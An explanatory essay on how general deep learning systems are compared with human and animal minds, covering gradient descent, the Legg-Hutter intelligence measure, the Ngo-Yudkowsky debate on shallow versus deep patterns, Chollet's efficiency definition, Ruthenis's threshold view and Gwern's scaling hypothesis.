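# How general are deep learning systems compared with human and animal minds?

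## What generality, shallow patterns and depth mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train large neural networks on examples instead of writing rules by hand. For most of the field's history, each network did one job, such as labelling photographs or playing Go. But a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can translate a letter, write a program and explain a point of contract law, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs.

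Researchers disagree about what this breadth consists of. A model might have very many separate tricks, each of which works in a narrow range of cases, or it might have general methods like those a person reuses across different problems. Much of the argument depends on comparing models with humans and other animals, but researchers also disagree about the origin of human generality. Both sides use "general", "shallow" and "deep" in several senses, often within one argument.

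### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A language model takes in text, turns each word into a long list of numbers, passes those numbers through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its settings, adds up the products, applies a fixed operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. Most language models also use attention, which adjusts the numbers for one word according to the words around it, so that the numbers for "bank" near "river" come to represent a riverbank.

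The settings are the network's parameters. In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) compare the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model to dials on a very big machine. Nobody sets them by hand. They start at random values, so the model produces gibberish at first.

Training proceeds example by example. The training program feeds in a passage without its last word, and the model gives its probabilities for that word. A loss function then turns the result into one number for how wrong the prediction was: large if the true word received a low probability, close to zero if it received nearly all of it. Calculus gives the slope of that error for each parameter, meaning how fast the error would rise or fall if the parameter changed slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step downhill:

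new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

This is gradient descent, and training repeats it over trillions of examples. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a textbook chapter, cautions that "learning" is a misleading word for mechanically reducing a number. Gradient descent favours whatever change lowers the error on the training examples, and a superficial shortcut can lower it just as well as a sound principle.

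A network for a single task trains on one kind of example, such as photographs with labels or film reviews with verdicts. Pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, uses text of nearly every kind. Sanderson and Sun estimate that reading the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, nonstop would take a person more than 2,600 years, and later models used far more. The task is always to predict the next word, but the text includes recipes, court rulings, computer code and sentences printed beside their translations, so getting better at any of these lowers the same prediction error. Another textbook from Manning lists translation, summarising and classification among the abilities that appear in this way, without training aimed at them. It adds that a model trained further on a narrow dataset can still outperform a general one at a specific task. After pretraining,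 developers adjust the parameters again, for instance with ratings from workers who flag unhelpful answers.

### Coverage and learning ability

People who call a system general may be referring to its coverage, which is how many kinds of task it already does well, or to its learning ability, which is how quickly and how well it learns tasks it was not prepared for.

Coverage and learning ability are easy to confuse because they usually go together in people. Eric Drexler distinguished them in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He imagined an expert in science or engineering who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert still solves hard problems brilliantly, and anyone would call this person intelligent. This person has kept their coverage but lost most of their ability to learn, whereas a bright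 child learns well but has little coverage so far.

Drexler noted that AI developers routinely make this separation, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. A chatbot whose parameters no longer change is more like the expert than the child, although it can still use new material within a conversation.

A trained network can be much less general than the algorithm that trained it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could play only Go, but variants of its learning algorithm went on to set records in chess and excel at Atari video games. Any answer to how general deep learning is therefore depends on whether it refers to the trained network or the algorithm.

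In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky treat generality as the ability to learn. They argue that no human ancestor ever had to build a skyscraper or a moon rocket, so genes cannot hold the knowledge of how to build one, and people must have learned it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, likewise defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

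Some researchers deny that humans are general at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world and that people cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with a program that is not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

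Part of this disagreement is over the word "generality". Soares and Yudkowsky grant that human intelligence is not universal and treat generality as a matter of degree. That is enough for comparing networks with people, provided there is some way to compare degrees.

### Why no formula settles the matter

The best-known attempt at a measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this picture. Intelligence, on their account, is the agent's success averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

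Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

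The formula gives sensible scores in clear cases. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere, so its score is tiny. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries something at random. That learner finds some regularity in many environments and outranks Deep Blue. They were less sure about people. Because much of the human brain serves the human senses, they thought a person might not score especially high beside some learning algorithms.

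The formula has serious faults as a measuring instrument. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Simple environments also dominate an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet those that need 100 or fewer almost completely determine the score.

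The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Switching computers changes K by no more than some fixed number of bits, but because K is in an exponent, a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference computer puts it as close to the top of the scale as one likes. They chose a computer that gives a very short description to a world where the first departure from that agent's behaviour ends all reward for ever. They regard such computers as unnatural, but they found no agreed test of what a natural one would be.

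Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise a philosophical objection to any single scale. They argue that goals and environments are so numerous and varied that any weighting of them would be arbitrary. They add that there is no natural way to weigh accumulated skill against flexible problem-solving, which are roughly coverage and learning ability.

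A small lemma in Leike and Hutter's paper may matter most to the dispute about deep learning. It shows that an agent can score almost as well as an ideal agent without doing any reasoning, by storing the ideal agent's actions up to some step in a lookup table. The table would be absurdly large, but it could stop there because rewards after that step count for very little. A measure of results therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has worked something out from one that has stored the answers.

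Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that there "isn't yet a mature formal theory" of generality and offer an illustration instead. They mention Legg and Hutter's definition only in a note.

### Alice, Beth and the map

Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs. To get to the hardware store, she learns to turn left on Third Street, turn left at the second light, go two more blocks, then turn right into the car park. She learns the routes to the grocery store and her office as separate lists. Beth memorises a map of the town.

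Alice may well be faster on her regular trips, since Beth has to plan. But without directions, Beth can find a dentist on a street neither has visited, and Alice can't. If Third Street is closed for repairs, Alice can't make even the first turn on her route to the hardware store, while Beth can go around. Beth can also look for the route with the least traffic at rush hour, which Alice can't do from a list of turns. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that Beth would even have an advantage in laying out streets for another town.

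Alice also has more to store than Beth. A town with 50 places worth visiting has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible trips from one to another. Alice needs a list for each trip, unless she goes by way of home every time, while Beth needs only one map.

Alice has used memorisation, which means storing particular cases. Suppose she also notices that every shop so far has been just off Third Street, and heads there whenever she needs to find a new one. She is then relying on a shallow pattern, a regularity that holds for cases like those already seen but fails when surface features change, as it will when a shop opens across the river. Beth's way of planning a route is a deep pattern, a procedure that captures why one set of turns leads to the dentist and another does not, and that she can reuse for trips quite unlike her earlier ones. The map in her head is a world model, an internal representation of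 the town's layout that she can use for questions she never practised.

An examiner who tested the two women only on trips to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office would see no difference between them, or would mark Alice higher. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to close a road or give them an unfamiliar address. A network trained on a large share of everything people have written also needs to be tested on unfamiliar problems, but it is hard to know which problems are unfamiliar to it. Experimenters have tried nearly this test on a network trained on taxi routes.

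Real cases are less clear-cut than this illustration. Alice could join parts of two routes together, and Beth's map could have gaps, so there are many positions between them. Beth's map also covers only one town. If she moved again, it would be of little direct use, but she would still have the ability to learn a new map quickly. A network could have a good world model of one domain but lack this ability, and so be slow to build a model of the next.

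### Three meanings of depth

The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network. In the lecture notes *Benefits of depth*, Fleuret gives 16 layers for VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, and between 34 and 152 for the ResNet family from 2015. He also explains that if a network's output is drawn as a graph made of straight segments, the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers but only linearly with their width. Extra layers can therefore let a network represent more complicated functions, but which function it learns depends on training.

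Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, each using the result of the last. The number depends on how a step is defined. 1Cademy's *Measuring the depth of the model*, a short course note, says that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, has a depth of one or three depending on the definition. Serial depth can also far exceed the number of layers. A language model produces one word at a time and uses each word as input for the next, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words can run through about 100,000 layers in sequence.

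The debate over generality is mostly about how far learned patterns go beyond the surface features of the examples. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo spoke of GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities. "Shallow" here describes the patterns GPT-3 learned, not the number of layers in its network, which is 96.

A network with many layers can still learn shallow patterns. Suppose we train a 152-layer network to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If green in the lower half of the picture predicts the label perfectly, the network can label every training picture correctly without learning what a cow looks like. Conversely, "distance equals speed times time" is about as deep as any pattern in travel, but using it takes a single multiplication.

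The best-known evidence of shallowness comes from image classifiers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount how researchers altered pictures in ways no person would notice and made a network misname what was in them. Critics concluded that such networks had never learned the concepts behind the labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. If they are right, a pattern may look like nonsense to a person and still carry information about the label. But a pattern that breaks under a change too small to see is not deep, even if it carries information about ordinary photographs, because it fails the test that Alice failed.

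Three views of language models start from these distinctions. The first is that the models store a vast number of shallow patterns but lack the deep, reusable reasoning that evolution gave humans. The second is that a network made to store enough patterns has to learn the deeper rules behind them. The third is that people's own generality came from scale, culture and wide experience.

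## The view that language models are broad but shallow

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated, in online chats, how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it would be extremely hard, and Ngo was more hopeful. They also disagreed about what GPT-3, then a year old, implied for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as general as a person.

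Yudkowsky's side of the debate is a set of replies to particular questions. He later asked readers not to treat any of his points as his main argument, because what he says in a conversation depends on what the other person already accepts.

### Memorised patterns

Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any goals in the outside world. He offered GPT-3 as partial evidence, since it could do some reasoning but did not pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to stone tools and to one another, so these abilities are less separate than they look. He considered GPT-3 a different case, describing it as "an interaction between tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and very unlike the way natural selection built humans.

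He used cars to explain what a deep pattern would be. A system that drives red cars very well can also drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one, because both tasks need almost the same skill. Similarly, people can design cars even though they have brain regions for vision and for coordinating movement but none for designing cars.

Ngo then suggested why evolution might have favoured such patterns. Genes do not pass on what parents know about the world, so each child has to learn it afresh, and Ngo thought people would be worse at novel tasks if this "genomic bottleneck" had been looser. Yudkowsky agreed. Memorisation by gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since every copy of a trained language model starts with what was learned in training already stored in its parameters.

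They also agreed on a rough test for shallowness, which is to see whether the system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to use the example of a future GPT-4 that could complete "27 * 18" but could not give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He withdrew it in the same sentence because Codex, a program-writing model OpenAI had just released, had shown that the two problems were similar for a neural network.

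Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was shallow but also general in some sense, and more general than he had expected. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued to him that AI systems would need separate training in many specific domains. Yudkowsky had expected more transfer between domains than Hanson did, at least from complex designs. GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had in mind and generalised more than he had claimed.

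### A well-read model and a weak student

In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) compared GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. Ngo thought GPT-3 might do better at talking about advanced science, since it at least recognised the terms. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had a real advantage in breadth, but said the breadth "doesn't add up because it lacks the depth" of even this person. He expected the person to overtake GPT-3 in any narrow subject after enough paid training, and he thought many such adults could learn to multiply six-digit numbers, which GPT-3 could not do.

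Ngo proposed an experiment in which people would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering simple questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned economics from a textbook, and that a fair comparison would give people a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then test how well they could imitate one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that fluent answers mattered much. Ngo asked him to imagine a later GPT that could hold a reasonable position in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that if its points came from the internet, it would be like a person with a very good memory who had happened to read the same argument the day before, and it would be no closer to doing science. New arguments would be different, but Ngo pointed out that novelty is hard to verify and that many professors may never have produced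 a new argument either.

Once fluent conversation was ruled out as evidence, Ngo asked what kind of thinking inventing nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, would require. Yudkowsky said a system would have to give up the generalisations behind its earlier answers, find new ways to represent the questions, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in areas where simulating a billion examples would take too much computation. Gradient descent could not train it directly in those areas, so patterns that depend on many similar cases would be of little use.

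### What Yudkowsky predicted and what he allowed

Yudkowsky made several statements about future systems in these exchanges, with varying confidence.

| Statement about future systems | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Adding more layers to GPT-3's design will by itself lead to a "GPT-6" that is a true AGI | He suspected not |
| The GPT design will match people at 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training examples | GPT-3 had not convinced him of this |
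| Gradient descent without much general intelligence will do better science than a "village idiot" | He suspected it would stop below that level |
| GPT-4 will write reasonable and correct scientific papers | He was "pretty sure" it would not |
| GPT-5, with the same design and more layers, will do so | Largely no |
| Within five years, people will find some way to get such papers out of shallow systems | He could not rule it out, but it would surprise him |
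| A shallow system will prove the ABC conjecture | He was unsure, but nothing in his theory ruled it out |

His reason for the first statement was that gradient descent had not run over "sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns" in training GPT-3. He also said that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, could search further ahead when given more computing power, while GPT-3 could not. He thought the first AGI would probably have this ability.

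Language models have since gained a similar way to get better answers from more computation. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and many models write out long reasoning before they reply. So later models don't test whether adding layers alone is enough. If one of them became an AGI, Yudkowsky could fairly say that its developers had added more than layers. But they added a further round of gradient descent on the same kind of network, which is a smaller change than "layers alone will not do it" might suggest.

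The statements about scientific papers look easier to check, and the five years end in late 2026, but a success could have two explanations. Yudkowsky said that if a system did write such papers, he would want to know whether its shallow patterns had added up to something deep, or whether science doesn't need depth and a system can do it with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute in place of one deep thought an hour. He found the second possibility imaginable but unlikely.

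Yudkowsky acknowledged that this view resembles an old complaint, that people stop calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. His variant is that the tasks AI masters sooner than expected are the ones that need less depth than people thought. Many people had expected Go to need much deeper thought than chess. He judged that AlphaGo did think more deeply than the chess machine Deep Blue, but not by as much as they expected. Driving needed more depth than expected, because shallow methods could not easily handle the rarest 0.1% of road conditions.

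These are reasonable interpretations of what happened, but nobody could have used them to predict it. To make predictions based on depth, someone has to say how deep a task is before a machine does it.

### Why proofs are a poor test

Yudkowsky gave the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c, as an example of a theorem only slightly beyond human reach. He described a system that practises on its own and memorises a huge number of fairly shallow patterns in mathematical proofs. An outer program, like the one in DeepMind's AlphaZero, would direct a very long search through combinations of those patterns. The system would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but memorising so many patterns and searching through them for so long might be enough to prove the conjecture.

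Such a system can work because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time, so the system can make a great many attempts, and a proof that passes the check is valid however the system found it. If a machine proves a famous open theorem, the proof alone therefore does not show whether the machine had deep patterns or a vast stock of shallow ones.

When Ngo wrote up his own position later that month, he assumed that Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become superhuman at proving theorems before AGI. Yudkowsky corrected him in a comment, saying he was "pretty fine" with the idea of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, before the AI that he feared would end the world arrived. He was much less willing to accept that such a machine could design working nanotechnology.

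Yudkowsky told Ngo that science differs from mathematics because scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to distinguish between them, and because people, rather than a program, must often judge the results. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go and yield to shallow methods. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics is shallower than science.

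AI systems have since produced striking results in mathematics. These results do not settle whether Yudkowsky is right, because a system could prove theorems either with deep patterns or by trying millions of shallow ideas. Experimental science would be a better test, because each trial is slow and expensive, so a system could not make up for shallow ideas by trying so many.

### The theory Yudkowsky withheld

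Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about what GPT-like systems lack, but he declined to publish them. He reasoned that describing a correct theory would help people build a technology he expected to kill everyone, and that an argument based on an incorrect theory would be unsound. He also held back because his attempts to explain the underlying ideas had mostly failed. He thought people might need to work through exercises to grasp them, and he had not worked out which ones to set.

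Yudkowsky's silence about the missing ingredient may be responsible, but it weakens his case, because nobody can check whether GPT-3 lacked it or whether a later model has acquired it. He proposed a way round this, arguing that learning almost any specific facts about general intelligence would move a person towards his position. Ngo answered that his experience had been the opposite, since he had found Yudkowsky's argument from the rise of humans over chimpanzees more convincing before he looked into the details.

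Yudkowsky kept part of his reasoning to himself, and this matters most on the point where he and Ngo came closest to agreeing. Ngo argued that a network has to start understanding patterns in order to memorise more and more of them. Yudkowsky commented "Correct", but he doubted that GPT-like designs could go on deepening in this way until they matched people. He said earlier kinds of network had run into trouble with the deeper patterns, and this kind might too. They still disagreed about how far one design could go, and the part Yudkowsky withheld contained his reasons for expecting it to stop short.

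### GPT-5 and a child

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Yudkowsky said that in some ways it went a bit further than he had thought the approach would scale. He and Soares put the view more cautiously in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another part of the online supplement to their book. They guess that a human child still reasons more generally than GPT-5. GPT-5 can recite from more textbooks, but they think it has plausibly memorised a far greater volume of shallower patterns than a child would use. A child plausibly handles comparable tasks with "deeper mental gears", and does better on some and worse on others.

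They also describe their impression that ChatGPT is "dumber in some deep sense" than people, even allowing for how little chatbots remember of past conversations. They acknowledge that some people would dispute this, pointing to advanced mathematics and programming that most humans cannot do. They also acknowledge that nobody was having this argument ten years earlier.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim to know what would close the gap. A little more scale might be enough, as it may have been for human brains, which resemble chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. Or the design behind ChatGPT may be too shallow, and today's models may make up for it with enormous amounts of practice on tasks where practice helps. In that case, the fix might take one new algorithm or four. "Nobody knows", they write. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that scale alone would fall short. By 2025 he and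 Soares treated this as one of several possibilities. They add that their warnings about AI do not depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a general intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet also believes that language models lack something basic, but he has published what he thinks it is. In *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook that he updated after March 2025, he turns his definition of intelligence as efficient learning into a ratio. In simplified form:

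intelligence = range of new situations handled ÷ (experience + built-in knowledge)

Skill at a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Engineers who know the task in advance can produce skill by supplying data. With nearly unlimited examples, Chollet says, even a program that only looks up the most similar past case could play video games better than people do. But it would need so much experience, and handle so few new situations, that its ratio would be tiny.

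He thinks deep learning scores badly on this measure because of how it generalises. A trained network is in effect a smooth curve through its training examples, in a space with many dimensions. The curve gives sensible values between examples that lie close together, which is called interpolation. Far from any example, the training data don't constrain the curve. A network that learned to square numbers from examples between 1 and 10 would probably do well at 5.5 and badly at 100.

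A network therefore needs examples spread densely over every situation it will face. Chollet says a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon. People worked out the physics and needed one or a few launches. He calls what networks do local generalisation and what people do extreme generalisation.

Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small text-processing programs, with the prompt acting as an address. In his account, a model asked to explain how to sort a list in the style of a pirate retrieves a piece of knowledge and a style, then applies one to the other. For some months after its release in 2022, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common online, and the model repeated the usual answer to it. Developers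 have since fixed that case and many others, but Chollet objects that they fix such failures one at a time without addressing the cause.

Chollet holds that scaling alone cannot overcome this, because a network with fixed parameters can only retrieve what it has stored. In 2018 and 2019 he designed ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from three or four examples. Language models that answered immediately barely improved at these puzzles between 2019 and 2025, although they grew about 50,000-fold.

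In 2024 the leading entries in a competition on these puzzles all used what Chollet calls test-time adaptation. Some trained the network further on each puzzle's examples, and others searched through many candidate solutions. That December OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, which passed the nominal human score. Chollet wrote that o3 was the first AI model to show signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about something new.

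He kept his definition, and o3 was still unimpressive by it. Its best result cost more than $20,000 per puzzle, which he compared to cracking a code with a supercomputer. He expects further progress to come from program synthesis, in which a system, guided by a neural network, searches for a short program that fits a few examples.

Chollet takes the 2024 results as support for his view that models needed to recombine their knowledge during the test, not just get bigger. But o3 is itself a language model, which OpenAI trained by gradient descent. If o3 shows fluid intelligence, the limit he described applies only to networks that must answer at once, not to everything gradient descent can produce. Parts of the same chapter still deny that language models can combine what they have learned into new programs, which is hard to reconcile with his account of o3.

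Chollet's standard also differs from Yudkowsky's. If a machine did good science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, Yudkowsky would have to rethink how much depth science needs. Chollet would first want to know how much data and computing the machine had used.

### Generality as a threshold

Chollet's ratio comes in degrees, but Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence is a property a system either has or lacks. He thinks much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky's circle and other researchers comes from this belief, though he does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky.

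His main analogy is with Turing-completeness in computing. A set of rules is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this is unable to do many calculations, however much time and memory it has. In the same way, Ruthenis argues, people can form a model of anything that has a mathematical description. They bundle the parts of a complicated thing into a new whole with its own rules, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Pen and paper help when working memory runs out. He clarified in a comment on the essay that he does not equate general intelligence with Turing-completeness.

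Ruthenis thinks language models lack this ability, and he suggests that they succeed by using modules built during training. Suppose a user tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model outputs 2, although that word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. In his account, the model has an arithmetic module with an empty slot for a variable's name, and it puts "vulpnftj" in that slot. More abstract modules sit above this one, for solving equations and then for mathematical reasoning in general, and others cover philosophy or literary analysis. Together they can deal with almost any prompt. But only gradient descent can build a new module, and it has stopped by the time anyone uses the model.

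Ruthenis admits this is very difficult to test from outside. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may resemble others in its training data. Asking it to found a new science would be a conclusive test, but most people would fail it too. A system that had only just crossed the threshold might also look much like one that had not, because it would still rely mostly on its old modules. He notes that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

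One commenter argued that Ruthenis's analogy with computing undermines his own view. Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which some extremely simple systems clear, and there is no further threshold above it. If general intelligence is similar, neural networks may have crossed the threshold in the 1990s. The commenter added that people once thought logic, strategy games, language and art each required a general core, but engineers found ways to do them piece by piece. Ruthenis replied that without a threshold he would expect some animals to behave in ways that people could never make sense of, whereas people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why. This is weak evidence, since people would not necessarily notice what they had failed to understand.

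In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis made the view easier to check. He described language models' abilities as scattered points in the space of possible problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. A model can therefore be excellent at one task and poor at another that would be just as easy for anyone who could do the first. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over to areas where answers are hard to verify, and that language models would still be tools rather than independent inventors in the 2030s. He made an exception for mathematics, writing that if AI "solved" it, his other predictions might no longer hold, but he did not say what solving it would involve. Yudkowsky had already allowed that even a shallow machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, so such a proof could count against Ruthenis's version of the view without affecting Yudkowsky's.

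By September 2025, Ruthenis was even more confident that language models would not scale to AGI. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he compared the industry to Cyc, a project to build general intelligence by entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc grew to 30 million statements and cost $200 million, but it never began to learn by itself. He also imagined an enormous flowchart which, like Leike and Hutter's lookup table, would act intelligently without working anything out, and he thought a big enough language model might do the same. He gave roughly a 20% chance that language models would transform the world or even destroy humanity, but said that such a model would still not be an AGI.

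On this account, no list of achievements could show that a language model is generally intelligent, because the claim is about how the model works inside. But Ruthenis's evidence in that comment was about how models perform. It came from using o3 for mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, and from other people's reports.

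## The view that breadth of training turns into depth

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo described a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, whereas Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ngo argued that to store more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts of a pattern from others. When the patterns come from the real world, this gradually produces a world model.

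Alice, who memorised routes while Beth memorised a map, could move along this spectrum. Suppose she has to learn all 2,450 trips in her town but has little memory to spare. If she notices that many of her lists share the same turns, she can save space by storing each stretch of road once and joining the stretches when she needs them. She would then have most of Beth's map, although she only set out to remember routes.

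Ngo's own example was the animal kingdom, where he saw a gradual change from memorised patterns to richer world models and more abstraction as non-human species become more intelligent. He expected deep learning to produce systems that reason about the world in increasingly impressive ways, but he had no strong opinion on how far this would take new designs.

He also admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he could not claim to have predicted their success.

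Yudkowsky agreed about the mechanism but doubted that GPT-like designs would reach human depth through it, because they would have to overlap far more patterns than people need.

### What is left to predict

Ngo did not explain why training would keep pushing a network towards deeper patterns. The essayist Gwern had offered an explanation the year before in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The explanation starts with how a model's prediction error falls during training.

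Gwern measures the error in bits per character. A model that gives the correct next character a probability of one half has an error of one bit for that character. A probability of one quarter means two bits, and each further halving adds another. The approximate stages are these:

| Error in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
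| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| 2 | Enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | As much as people know when they do the same task |

A model learns easy regularities such as spelling first because they help it predict almost every character. Its remaining errors are then in places where those regularities don't help. For example, in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things", a model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 57 characters, but learning more about spelling won't reduce it.

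The errors that remain later in training are rarer still. The model might write that a character who was alive ten sentences ago is suddenly dead, or that ice cream melts in a freezer. Gwern estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the model's average loss. But they make up the whole gap between a good model and a person, and a model can close it only by learning about causes, motives and logic. Text comes from people who were thinking about a world, so a perfect predictor would need to model both the people and the world.

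Only part of this argument rests on measurement. Researchers had found that prediction error falls smoothly as training uses more computing power, and GPT-3 stayed on the curve. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, Gwern gives the formula

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here the error is measured per token (a word or piece of a word), and C is the amount of computation. One unit of C is the computation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second, and GPT-3 used about 3,640 units. Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 10%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 28%.

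The formula gives the size of the error but not what a model has to learn to reduce it. Gwern assumed that real training would reduce the error enough for deep patterns to matter, and that gradient descent would then find them. In an imaginary interview, Gwern answered "I don't know" when asked what larger models would learn. Gwern also listed several ways this could fail. There might not be enough text in the world, the necessary models might be impossibly large, or the design might stop improving. A model might also go on absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. Gwern had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, "too much like a magic trick", until GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind.

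The most serious possibility is that models just keep absorbing facts, and it is more likely because a deep error adds so little to the training loss. If fixing such an error lowers the loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit, gradient descent does little to correct it, while the internet contains a nearly endless supply of names, dates and stock phrases to store. A model could keep improving for years by storing those. Its answers would look more and more thoughtful, and its error curve would look the same as if it were learning to think.

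### Too many sums for a table

A model can't get far in arithmetic by storing more cases. There are about 10^20 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. Each answer takes about 34 bits to store, so a complete table would need around 3.4 × 10^21 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10^13 bits in total, so the table would fill more than 200 million such models. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers must therefore be using some kind of rule.

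Gwern used the same reasoning to explain why networks memorise first and generalise later. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so at first memorising them is the simpler solution. Each new sum adds to what the network must store, until the general method, which stays the same size, becomes simpler. Researchers have since watched small networks switch from memorising to a general method during training.

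In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) bases a definition of knowledge on this kind of counting. Choi starts with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in fluent Chinese by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding.

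Choi argues that the rulebook must contain a method, because a book with finitely many pages can't list answers to the unlimited number of addition questions a visitor could ask in Chinese. A list couldn't cover ordinary conversation either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. On Choi's definition, a system knows a subject if the number of different correct answers it can give grows without limit while the system stays the same size.

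This proof assumes a room that never fails, but real models do. More importantly, a network doesn't need the full rule to do far better than a table. For example, a network could work out each digit of a sum by looking at two columns, the one it is filling in and the one to its right, in case there is a carry. It could store all 10,000 combinations of the four digits in those columns and reuse that small table for every column. On random ten-digit numbers, it would get the whole answer right about 65% of the time. If it looked at three columns, it would need a million entries and would be right about 96% of the time.

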